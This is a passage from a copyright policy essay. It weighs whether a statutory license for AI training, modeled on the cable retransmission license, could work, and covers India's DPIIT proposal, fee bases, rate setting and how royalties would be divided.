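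Kristelia García of Georgetown described a possible statutory license for AI on a 2024 panel, published in *No Advance Permission Required* (Levy, Mustico and colleagues, 2024). She called herself a devil's advocate and was not sure the license was a good idea. Her model was the pair of licenses for digital music transmission in sections 112 and 114, which set different rates for different kinds of service. An AI license could similarly set different rates for different kinds of work.

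García argued mainly that private bargaining would hurt competition, because the largest companies will get licenses while startups may get worse terms or no license at all. A statutory license offers everyone the same public terms. She mentioned the cable and satellite licenses only in passing, saying that as far as she knew they worked quite well. That fairly describes section 111 for cable operators, but copyright owners were still litigating in 2026 over royalties that operators began paying in 2014.

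Jacob Noti-Victor, in *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses* (2020), also looked beyond the cost of negotiating. He argued that a regulated price can serve a policy goal, such as encouraging new ways of distributing works, and need not match a free-market price. He wrote mainly about music, but if his argument were applied to AI, Congress could deliberately set a low rate for new developers. Copyright owners would call that a subsidy at their expense.

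Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun propose a fuller scheme for AI in *Consent and Compensation* (2024). Owners could object to the use of their works, and AI companies would then have to remove those works from their datasets. Companies would pay a levy for the remaining unlicensed works, and the money would go to their owners. The levy resembles a statutory license, but section 111 gives program owners no way to object.

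In *Using Past Legislation as a Template for Future AI Licensing Legislation*, Keeley (2025) would limit the statute to works that private deals do not cover. Joe Keeley was chief intellectual property counsel in both the House and the Senate and the lead negotiator of the 2018 Music Modernization Act. He expects private deals to continue for works whose owners are easy to find. For other works, Congress could borrow from the failed orphan works bills of 2006 and 2008. A developer would search for the owner, use the work if the search failed, and pay if the owner appeared. He thinks a collective organization, or perhaps a statutory license, might protect small owners better.

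Keeley also points out that the music precedents are limited because each dealt with one type of work and a specific group of users. Colin Rushing of the Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, made the same point on García's panel. Section 111 is the better precedent on this point because it licenses films, news, sports, sermons and songs together for a single fee and leaves the owners to divide the money. But those owners fall into eight organized groups, while Keeley notes that photographers have at least four trade associations, none of which licenses its members' work, and that many bloggers would not qualify to join the Authors Guild.

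### Learnright

Pasquale has since worked on a different proposal with Thomas Malone of MIT and Andrew Ting. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025) proposes giving copyright owners a new exclusive right, called a learnright, over the use of their works to train AI. A developer would have to buy a license from the owner or train on something else.

A statute that required permission for training but created no compulsory license would adopt only the first half of the 1976 bargain. Its one clear advantage for copyright owners over waiting for the courts is that Congress would have decided that training needs permission. But the statute would have to limit fair use expressly. All the exclusive rights in the Copyright Act are subject to section 107, so developers could otherwise plead fair use against the new right, as they already do against the existing one.

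Learnright also would not reduce the cost of negotiating licenses, and developers use far more works than any cable system relays. Owners could form collectives, as songwriters did. Until they did, large publishers would benefit much more than individual authors, and so would the developers that could afford to make deals with those publishers.

Sag wants Congress to move in the other direction by amending section 107 to recognize that copying works to extract unprotected information is highly transformative. Courts would still weigh the other fair use factors, so the amendment would strengthen the developers' defense without guaranteeing that it succeeds.

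### Has the market failed?

The Copyright Office has long held that a statutory license is justified only when the market cannot work. Congress has found that kind of failure in several situations. In 1909 it feared that one company would monopolize piano rolls. In 1976 it thought that cable systems could not negotiate with every program owner. It described the 1988 satellite license as a temporary measure until a market developed. In 2018 it created a blanket license for music streaming because negotiating song by song was worthwhile for only a limited number of songs.

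Copyright owners say that nothing similar has happened with AI. The Authors Guild told the Office it saw no indication that AI licensing markets had failed or were likely to. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023. Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing that year, and the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from its deals. On García's panel, the music consultant Adam Parness pointed out that YouTube and TikTok license music privately on a very large scale because their video services do not qualify for the statutory license.

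These deals show that developers will pay for large, well-organized collections, but they are weaker evidence about other material. Sag argues that in many of them, developers are paying for access to material, or for letting an AI system look up current pages when it answers a question. Reddit charges about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, whose copyright it does not own. The Copyright Office accepted that the growth in licensing did not prove that developers could license everything they needed.

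Any failure, then, concerns scattered works whose owners are hard to find or not worth negotiating with. Congress identified a similar problem in 1976, but a cable operator relayed a station's whole schedule as it aired, so a single owner's refusal could disrupt the service. An AI developer can leave out a book whose owner refuses. Some developers have trained models entirely on licensed and public domain works, although others told the Office that licensing could not supply the quantity and variety they needed.

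The present market is also a poor guide to how many licensing deals developers would make if they knew they had to pay. As the Office observed, some buy licenses because they fear losing in court, while others may decline because they expect to win.

Developers object to the whole inquiry because they say training doesn't infringe copyright. Their trade groups made this argument to the Copyright Office, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association compared a model to a reader, who owes no fee for learning from a book. The cable precedent partly answers this objection, because Congress required cable operators to pay for retransmissions that had not infringed copyright. A ruling that training is fair use would not prevent Congress from requiring developers to pay as well.

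Congress might have more reason to hesitate this time. Sag points out that developers can move training to another country, whereas a cable system in West Virginia had to stay near its subscribers. But Bruni argues that training may draw value from creative work without sustaining the incentive to produce more of it, even when the output replaces no particular book. If that is right, it supports some kind of payment, though it does not show that a statutory license is better than learnright or a tax, which Sag considers the honest way to redistribute money from AI companies.

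The Copyright Office recommended against intervention for now. It warned that a statutory license fixes rates and terms, takes years to design, and becomes so embedded in an industry that Congress cannot easily remove it. Section 111 supports this warning, since Congress has kept it even though the Office has twice recommended moving toward ending it. But the Office has been wary of such licenses for decades, so its advice on AI reflects that general wariness as well as the evidence about training.

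Where voluntary licensing fails for a type of work, the Office would consider an extended collective license first. An organization representing many owners of such works would negotiate a price, and the law would extend the agreement to all other owners unless they opted out. Owners could still refuse, and the government would supervise without setting the rate. The Authors Guild suggested using such a license to pay authors for past training and letting those who opted out keep their right to sue. Spain's government proposed an extended collective license for AI training in November 2024 and later withdrew the proposal.

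Neither side asked for a statutory license when the Copyright Office collected comments in 2023. Music groups noted "virtually no support from would-be licensees," and most copyright owners who addressed the question opposed the idea. The comments predate the fair use rulings, and positions may shift as one side starts to lose in court. Still, the lack of support contrasts with 1976, when the cable and film industries themselves agreed on a royalty formula.

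### If the Supreme Court rules for developers

Keeley, writing before the California rulings, did not expect serious negotiations until the Supreme Court had decided whether training requires a license. If the Court held that licenses are "rarely, if ever, needed," he thought the debate would effectively be over. He considered it highly unlikely that Congress would overturn such a decision, because it struggles to pass much more urgent bills.

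Copyright owners have lost in court before and then won royalties from Congress. Composers lost at the Supreme Court in 1908, and Congress gave them a statutory royalty in 1909. Program owners lost there in 1968 and 1974, and Congress gave them a royalty in 1976. In both cases the justices had described the problem as one for Congress. But Congress does not always side with the party that lost. Sag notes that Congress wrote protection for internet providers into the Copyright Act, building on a court ruling that had already favored them.

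Program owners won royalties partly because cable operators still needed the FCC to loosen its limits on distant signals. AI developers would need a comparable reason to bargain, and a narrow Supreme Court ruling could give them one. If the Court excused training on purchased books but not on pirated ones, or left developers liable when a model reproduced a work, they would still face damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed and might accept a royalty in exchange for immunity. A ruling that excused training regardless of the source would give them much less reason to do so.

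The Court's reasoning would also matter. *Fortnightly* depended on the meaning of "perform" in a 1909 statute, so Congress could change the result without disputing anything the justices had said about the market. A fair use decision would directly weigh training's effect on the market. If the justices found that training did authors little harm, opponents of a royalty would have a policy argument to take to Congress as well as a legal victory. Copyright owners would have the stronger policy argument if the justices found serious harm but excused it.

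The cable provision also passed as part of a larger bill, the general revision of copyright law. Keeley doubts that a separate bill on unrepresented works could compete for attention. Owners would probably need to agree among themselves and then get a royalty added to broader AI legislation. Agreement will be difficult while large publishers are selling their own licenses and many individual authors have nobody to sell theirs.

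On present evidence, Keeley's forecast is a better guide than the cable history to what would follow a broad court victory for developers. The White House helped force the cable settlement, but the current administration opposes a general duty to pay. The cable history would be more useful if the ruling were narrow, or if developers needed a federal law badly enough to accept a royalty as part of it.

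The cable model is less helpful if the Supreme Court rules for copyright owners, because cable operators had the stronger legal position when they negotiated. Developers would then be the ones seeking a statutory license, and owners with valuable catalogs would have little reason to accept one. Keeley expects more private bargaining in that case, with Congress turning to the works that private licenses still did not cover.

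## Drafting an AI training license on the cable pattern

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed a statutory license for AI training. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) covers most of the choices an American drafter would face and departs from section 111 on several.

| Choice | Cable | India's proposal |
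|---|---|---|
| Works | Everything on the stations a system relays | Everything the developer can lawfully access |
| Can an owner refuse? | No | No |
| Who pays | Every cable system, though small ones pay little | Any developer that earns revenue from a model |
| Base for the fee | Subscriber receipts and the number of distant stations | Worldwide revenue from the model |
| Who sets the rate | Congress, with limited adjustments by the Copyright Royalty Judges | A government committee, every three years |
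| Division | By the estimated market value of each category | By how much of each class of work the developer used |
| Past use | Free | Developers pay for models they have already trained |

Neither side in India had asked for this. The content industry wanted voluntary licensing, and most technology companies wanted a free exception. The proposal has since stalled. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), the committee had still not prepared the follow-up paper the government had promised by February.

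In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant ANI, a news agency, a temporary order against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. The judge found provisionally that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, he also thought that developing a model would be uneconomic if it required licenses from many sources. A single blanket license would remove that difficulty, but the ruling gives developers a reason to resist paying for one.

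### Works and uses

Section 111 licenses only relaying a broadcast unaltered. The closest equivalent for AI would license only copying works for training, including later retraining and fine-tuning. A draft law in a study for the European Parliament, which DPIIT quotes, has roughly this scope and does not cover use of the finished model.

The license should exclude retrieval, the use of current pages to answer a question, although developers would prefer to have it covered. The U.S. Copyright Office found that such answers are more likely to contain protected expression, and that a reader satisfied by a summary will not pay for the original. A royalty that made up for those lost readers would have to be much higher, and publishers already sell this kind of access. The case for licensing outputs is even weaker. A cable operator that alters a program loses the protection of section 111, and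 a developer whose model reproduces a song's lyrics should likewise remain open to a lawsuit. The license should also exclude datasets made for sale as training material, because training is their main market.

Because AI developers, unlike cable operators, can choose which works they use, Congress could limit the license to types of work that private deals do not cover. Someone would then have to list those types and revise the list as markets grew. A license for all works would be simpler, but it would cap what owners could charge for permission in private deals. Owners could still charge for access to their works. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, points out that developers mostly want data that publishers hold, and they would not get that data through a statute.

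The same freedom to choose makes an opt-out more practical for AI than it was for cable. Some authors do not want to be paid. In her notes on the Berkeley symposium, Tushnet, who helped found a large fan fiction archive, compared payment for training to a guest offering to pay for dinner at her house. DPIIT rejected an opt-out because small creators would not know about it, and because copies of their work circulate without the labels that record a refusal. A public registry that developers had to check by content rather than by label would partly address the second objection, but it would not remove a work from a model already trained on it.

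India's requirement of lawful access is worth copying. Under it, a developer could not use the license to get around a paywall. An American version should also make clear that the license does not excuse downloading from a pirate library.

### Who pays

An AI model can involve more companies than a broadcast. One company may train it, another may adapt it, and a third may sell an app built on it. DPIIT would charge the original developer, or whoever buys the model from it, and let developers and their licensees decide by contract who pays. If Congress charged every company in the chain, it would have to let each company deduct what it paid for the model, or Congress would collect the royalty several times on the same sale.

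Models that anyone can download are harder to fit into such a license. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that no company could track what other people did with its models or afford fees based on those uses. Congress could instead charge the businesses that make money from such a model, but the collecting body would have to find them.

India's information technology ministry wanted to exempt developers with little revenue. The committee's majority refused, because a fee set as a percentage of revenue would be small for such developers and no developer would owe anything before its first sale. Startups would still have paperwork, but a token flat fee, like the one for the smallest cable systems, would spare them most of the accounting.

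The statute should exempt nonprofit research, because a low rate would not be enough for universities. In a November 2025 talk, transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), Samuelson noted that students train their own models on copyrighted works, and that none of the companies in court has a reason to defend them separately. These students would owe nothing under a fee based on revenue, but one who failed to file for the license might become an infringer. The exemption should end if a company later sells the model, and the statute should state that it does not narrow fair use. That statement may not reassure everyone, since Tushnet records that worries about fair use slowed the orphan works bills even though a similar clause was on offer.

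### The base for the fee

Section 111 bases the fee on the cable operator's revenue and a rough count of what the operator used. Revenue is the easier half to copy for AI, because the fee would grow with a developer's success and be due only when there is money to pay it. However, a company that builds a model into its search engine or office software must decide how much of its revenue came from the model, and a company that keeps its best model for internal use may have no sales to report. Even cable operators, who sell a monthly subscription, were still disputing the meaning of gross receipts in 2026.

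Computing power is easier to meter, and a charge on it would cover internal models. But a startup would owe that charge before it had earned anything, which is why DPIIT opposed upfront fees. Computing power is also a poor measure of copying, since a developer can use a lot of it to improve a model through trial and error on math problems, which involves few copyrighted works.

A charge on data would most closely resemble cable's count of distant stations. A developer that relied on public domain works would pay little. But unless someone weighted the count, a page of spam would cost as much as a page of a novel. A developer could also avoid the charge by training on another model's output.

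Revenue is the most workable of the three bases, provided developers get a credit for works they have licensed privately. Without it, a developer that had already paid publishers would pay twice for the same works.

### The rate

Cable's nearly fixed rates make costs predictable, but they would suit AI badly because nobody knows what the industry will look like in ten years. Rate-setting under India's existing broadcast license takes years, so DPIIT would have a committee of officials and outside experts review the AI rate every three years, and the rate could be challenged in court. In the United States, such a committee might be fast but would be exposed to politics. An administration that opposed paying for training could appoint members who set the rate near zero. The Copyright Royalty Judges would be slower but more independent.

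The obvious standard for setting the rate is market value, but prices in existing deals also reflect access to data and the fear of lawsuits. Another study for the European Parliament, quoted by DPIIT, recommends the lowest royalty that maintains the supply of creative work. That goal is clearer, but applying it requires evidence of how many works authors would not produce without the royalty.

### A worked illustration

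The figures below are an illustration, not a proposed rate. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Annualized revenue scales a shorter period up to a year, so the two companies had not necessarily earned that much in twelve months. If developers earned $100 billion in a year, a fee of 1 percent would raise $1 billion. The table divides that sum equally, before any costs.

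| Works sharing the pool | Payment per work |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | $2,000 |
| 100 million | $10 |
| 1 billion | $1 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 |

The *Bartz* settlement is weak support for the top row because it did not set a price for training. According to Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for an estimated 500,000 books, which comes to $3,000 each. Judge Alsup had already excused the training itself, and the company settled because it faced a trial, and possibly enormous damages, over about 7 million pirated books. The settlement was also a single payment, whereas a royalty would recur every year. An earlier settlement, over Google's scanning of library books, would have paid $60 a book plus a share of later revenue, but the court rejected it.

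### The objections from scale

Developers told the U.S. Copyright Office that no rate could work. TechNet, a trade group, argued that a meaningful royalty on tens of billions of works would cripple the industry, while an affordable one would give each author almost nothing. The venture capital firm a16z said that more than negligible payments would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

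Charging a percentage of revenue, as in the illustration, answers half of this objection, because adding works does not raise the total bill. Paying $2,000 for each of a billion works, by contrast, would cost $2 trillion, twenty times the industry's assumed revenue. But under a percentage fee, each added work makes the shares smaller, and the table shows how quickly they shrink. The Copyright Alliance, which represents owners, replied that small royalties are no reason to pay nothing. That is a good reply for a publisher with a million articles, which would receive $1 million at a dollar per work, but a poor one for someone with a dozen blog posts, who would receive $12.

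According to Tushnet's account of the Berkeley symposium, Sag said that the music society ASCAP doesn't send checks for less than $100 or direct deposits for less than $1, and that it works because authors whose songs have negligible value go unpaid. Under an AI license, everyone who had ever posted online would be owed money. If finding and paying each owner cost $1, a pool shared by a billion owners of one work each would be used up before anyone received anything. The administrators could still pay large owners, but those owners can make their own deals. Sag concluded that the scheme would just be a tax, and that Congress should pass a tax if it wants one.

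This is a convincing argument against paying everyone, but less so against a license that pays only some people, since ASCAP is a successful example of one. Sag's division between large owners and casual posters also leaves out novelists, photographers and others who earn a living from their work but whose collections are too small to interest a developer.

Samuelson lists further obstacles. Nobody knows who owns much of what is on the internet. Authors and publishers may both claim the training rights under contracts written before anyone had thought of such rights. Outside music, the United States has few bodies that could collect and pay out royalties, and those bodies might need an exemption from antitrust law. A duty to pay could also keep new companies out of the market. She expects that transaction costs would probably far exceed the payments.

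A statute could remove some of these obstacles. Section 111 already has an antitrust exemption, and Congress could set how authors and publishers divide the money. DPIIT's proposal would let the government name representatives for creators who have no collecting body, until they form one. Developers could train on works whose owners are unknown, but those owners would still be hard to pay. Samuelson herself says in the Silicon Flatirons transcript that it is not very persuasive for a company to argue that it should get works for free because it copied billions of them, when it would have had to pay for a smaller number.

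### Dividing the pool

The cable system handles large numbers of works by dividing the money among categories before anyone considers individual works. If books received 20 percent of the pool in the illustration, and owners claimed 500,000 of them, each book would earn $400, regardless of how many social media posts shared another category. The drawback is that claimants fight over the percentages, and in cable those disputes have lasted more than a decade for some years' royalties.

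DPIIT hopes to avoid such a fight by splitting the pool by how much of each class of work the developer reports using. That would be quicker than estimating market value, but it needs a common measure for text, music and video. Video files are far larger than books, so a split by file size would give filmmakers most of the money regardless of how useful their works were for training.

Within a category, paying only royalties above a minimum amount would keep administrative costs down, but most people whose writing developers used would receive nothing. A collective fund could instead spend a category's share on grants or pensions for its authors. This would reach people whose individual royalties were too small to send, but payments would no longer be tied to anyone's own work, which would concede much of Sag's point about a tax.

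Research on attribution, which tries to trace a model's output or performance back to its training data, suggests a more exact method. Jiachen Wang and colleagues have proposed dividing royalties by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each contributor's share is based on the average improvement in the result when that contributor joins each possible combination of the others. Thirty works can form more than a billion combinations, so anyone applying the formula to a large dataset would have to approximate.

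DPIIT rejected the method because it doubted that it could capture how works interact inside a neural network. It cited a 2024 comment by Sag, Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman that "no attribution technique" had been shown to work with complex generative models. That comment is two years old and comes from scholars who doubt that licensing can work, so a drafter should ask for a current technical review. Until such a review shows that a technique works with these models, the statute should not make individual payments depend on attribution.

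Attribution might help sooner with dividing royalties among categories of works. Eight categories, the number in cable, have only 256 combinations, so researchers could train small models on each combination. They could offer the results to the Copyright Royalty Judges as evidence, much as economists now offer regressions. The parties would then argue over whether small models predict the behavior of large ones.

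### Money without an owner

Section 111 divides the whole pool among owners who file claims, so they in effect collect the share of those who don't. In the illustration, if owners claimed 100 million of the billion works, they would receive $10 per work instead of $1. The rule costs little to administer and suits an industry in which most owners are businesses with lawyers. Applied to AI, it would transfer money from people who had never heard of the license to those who had.

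DPIIT would have each collecting body keep a database in which any owner, member or not, could register works for payment. The 2018 music law created a similar database for American streaming royalties. Registration helps owners who come forward, but drafters still have to decide what happens to money that no one claims. Collecting bodies that can give it to their members have little reason to search hard for other owners, and developers who get it back have little reason to keep good records. Holding the money for a few years and then moving it to a collective fund avoids both problems. By Tushnet's account, Jennifer Urban of Berkeley raised a more basic doubt at the symposium, saying that collecting money for owners who do not exist does nothing to support copyright. A drafter who agreed could set a lower rate from the start.

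### Past training

Cable systems paid nothing for their retransmissions before 1978, which had not infringed. AI developers' past copying may have infringed, and a license that covered only new training would favor the companies that had trained first. Samuelson remarks that established firms would be happy to see it become harder for others to follow them. Charging a percentage of current revenue, regardless of when a model was trained, would treat old and new models the same and avoid the need to calculate back payments.

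Developers would want a release from past claims in return. Owners with strong cases would object and might argue that Congress was taking their property. DPIIT would charge for past training but leave the courts to decide whether developers had obtained their copies lawfully. That would preserve claims like the one Anthropic settled, but it would give developers less reason to support the law, because piracy claims are the largest risk some of them face.

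### Training abroad

Because developers can train models in other countries, the fee would have to be based on sales. India's proposal does this by taking a share of worldwide revenue, but if twenty countries each took 1 percent, a developer would owe 20 percent of that revenue. Congress could instead charge only revenue from American customers. If those customers supplied half the revenue in the illustration, the pool would shrink to $500 million.

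Training abroad also poses a legal difficulty. Singapore, for example, allows commercial copying for data analysis and does not let copyright owners opt out. A company that trained a model there could say that it had made no copies in the United States and needed no American license. Congress would then have to make payment a condition of selling the service to Americans, which would again look more like a tax than a copyright royalty.

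Treaties also limit what Congress can do. Under their three-step test, exceptions to copyright must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice its author. Some copyright owners told the U.S. Copyright Office that treating AI training as fair use would fail this test. They could make the same objection to a license that covered every kind of work, although the royalty would help answer the complaint about prejudice. Foreign owners would expect a share of the royalties, like the share Canadian program owners receive from cable.

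Private licenses avoid some of these problems. Gervais observed at the symposium that parties to a contract can agree on terms across borders while still disagreeing about the scope of fair use.
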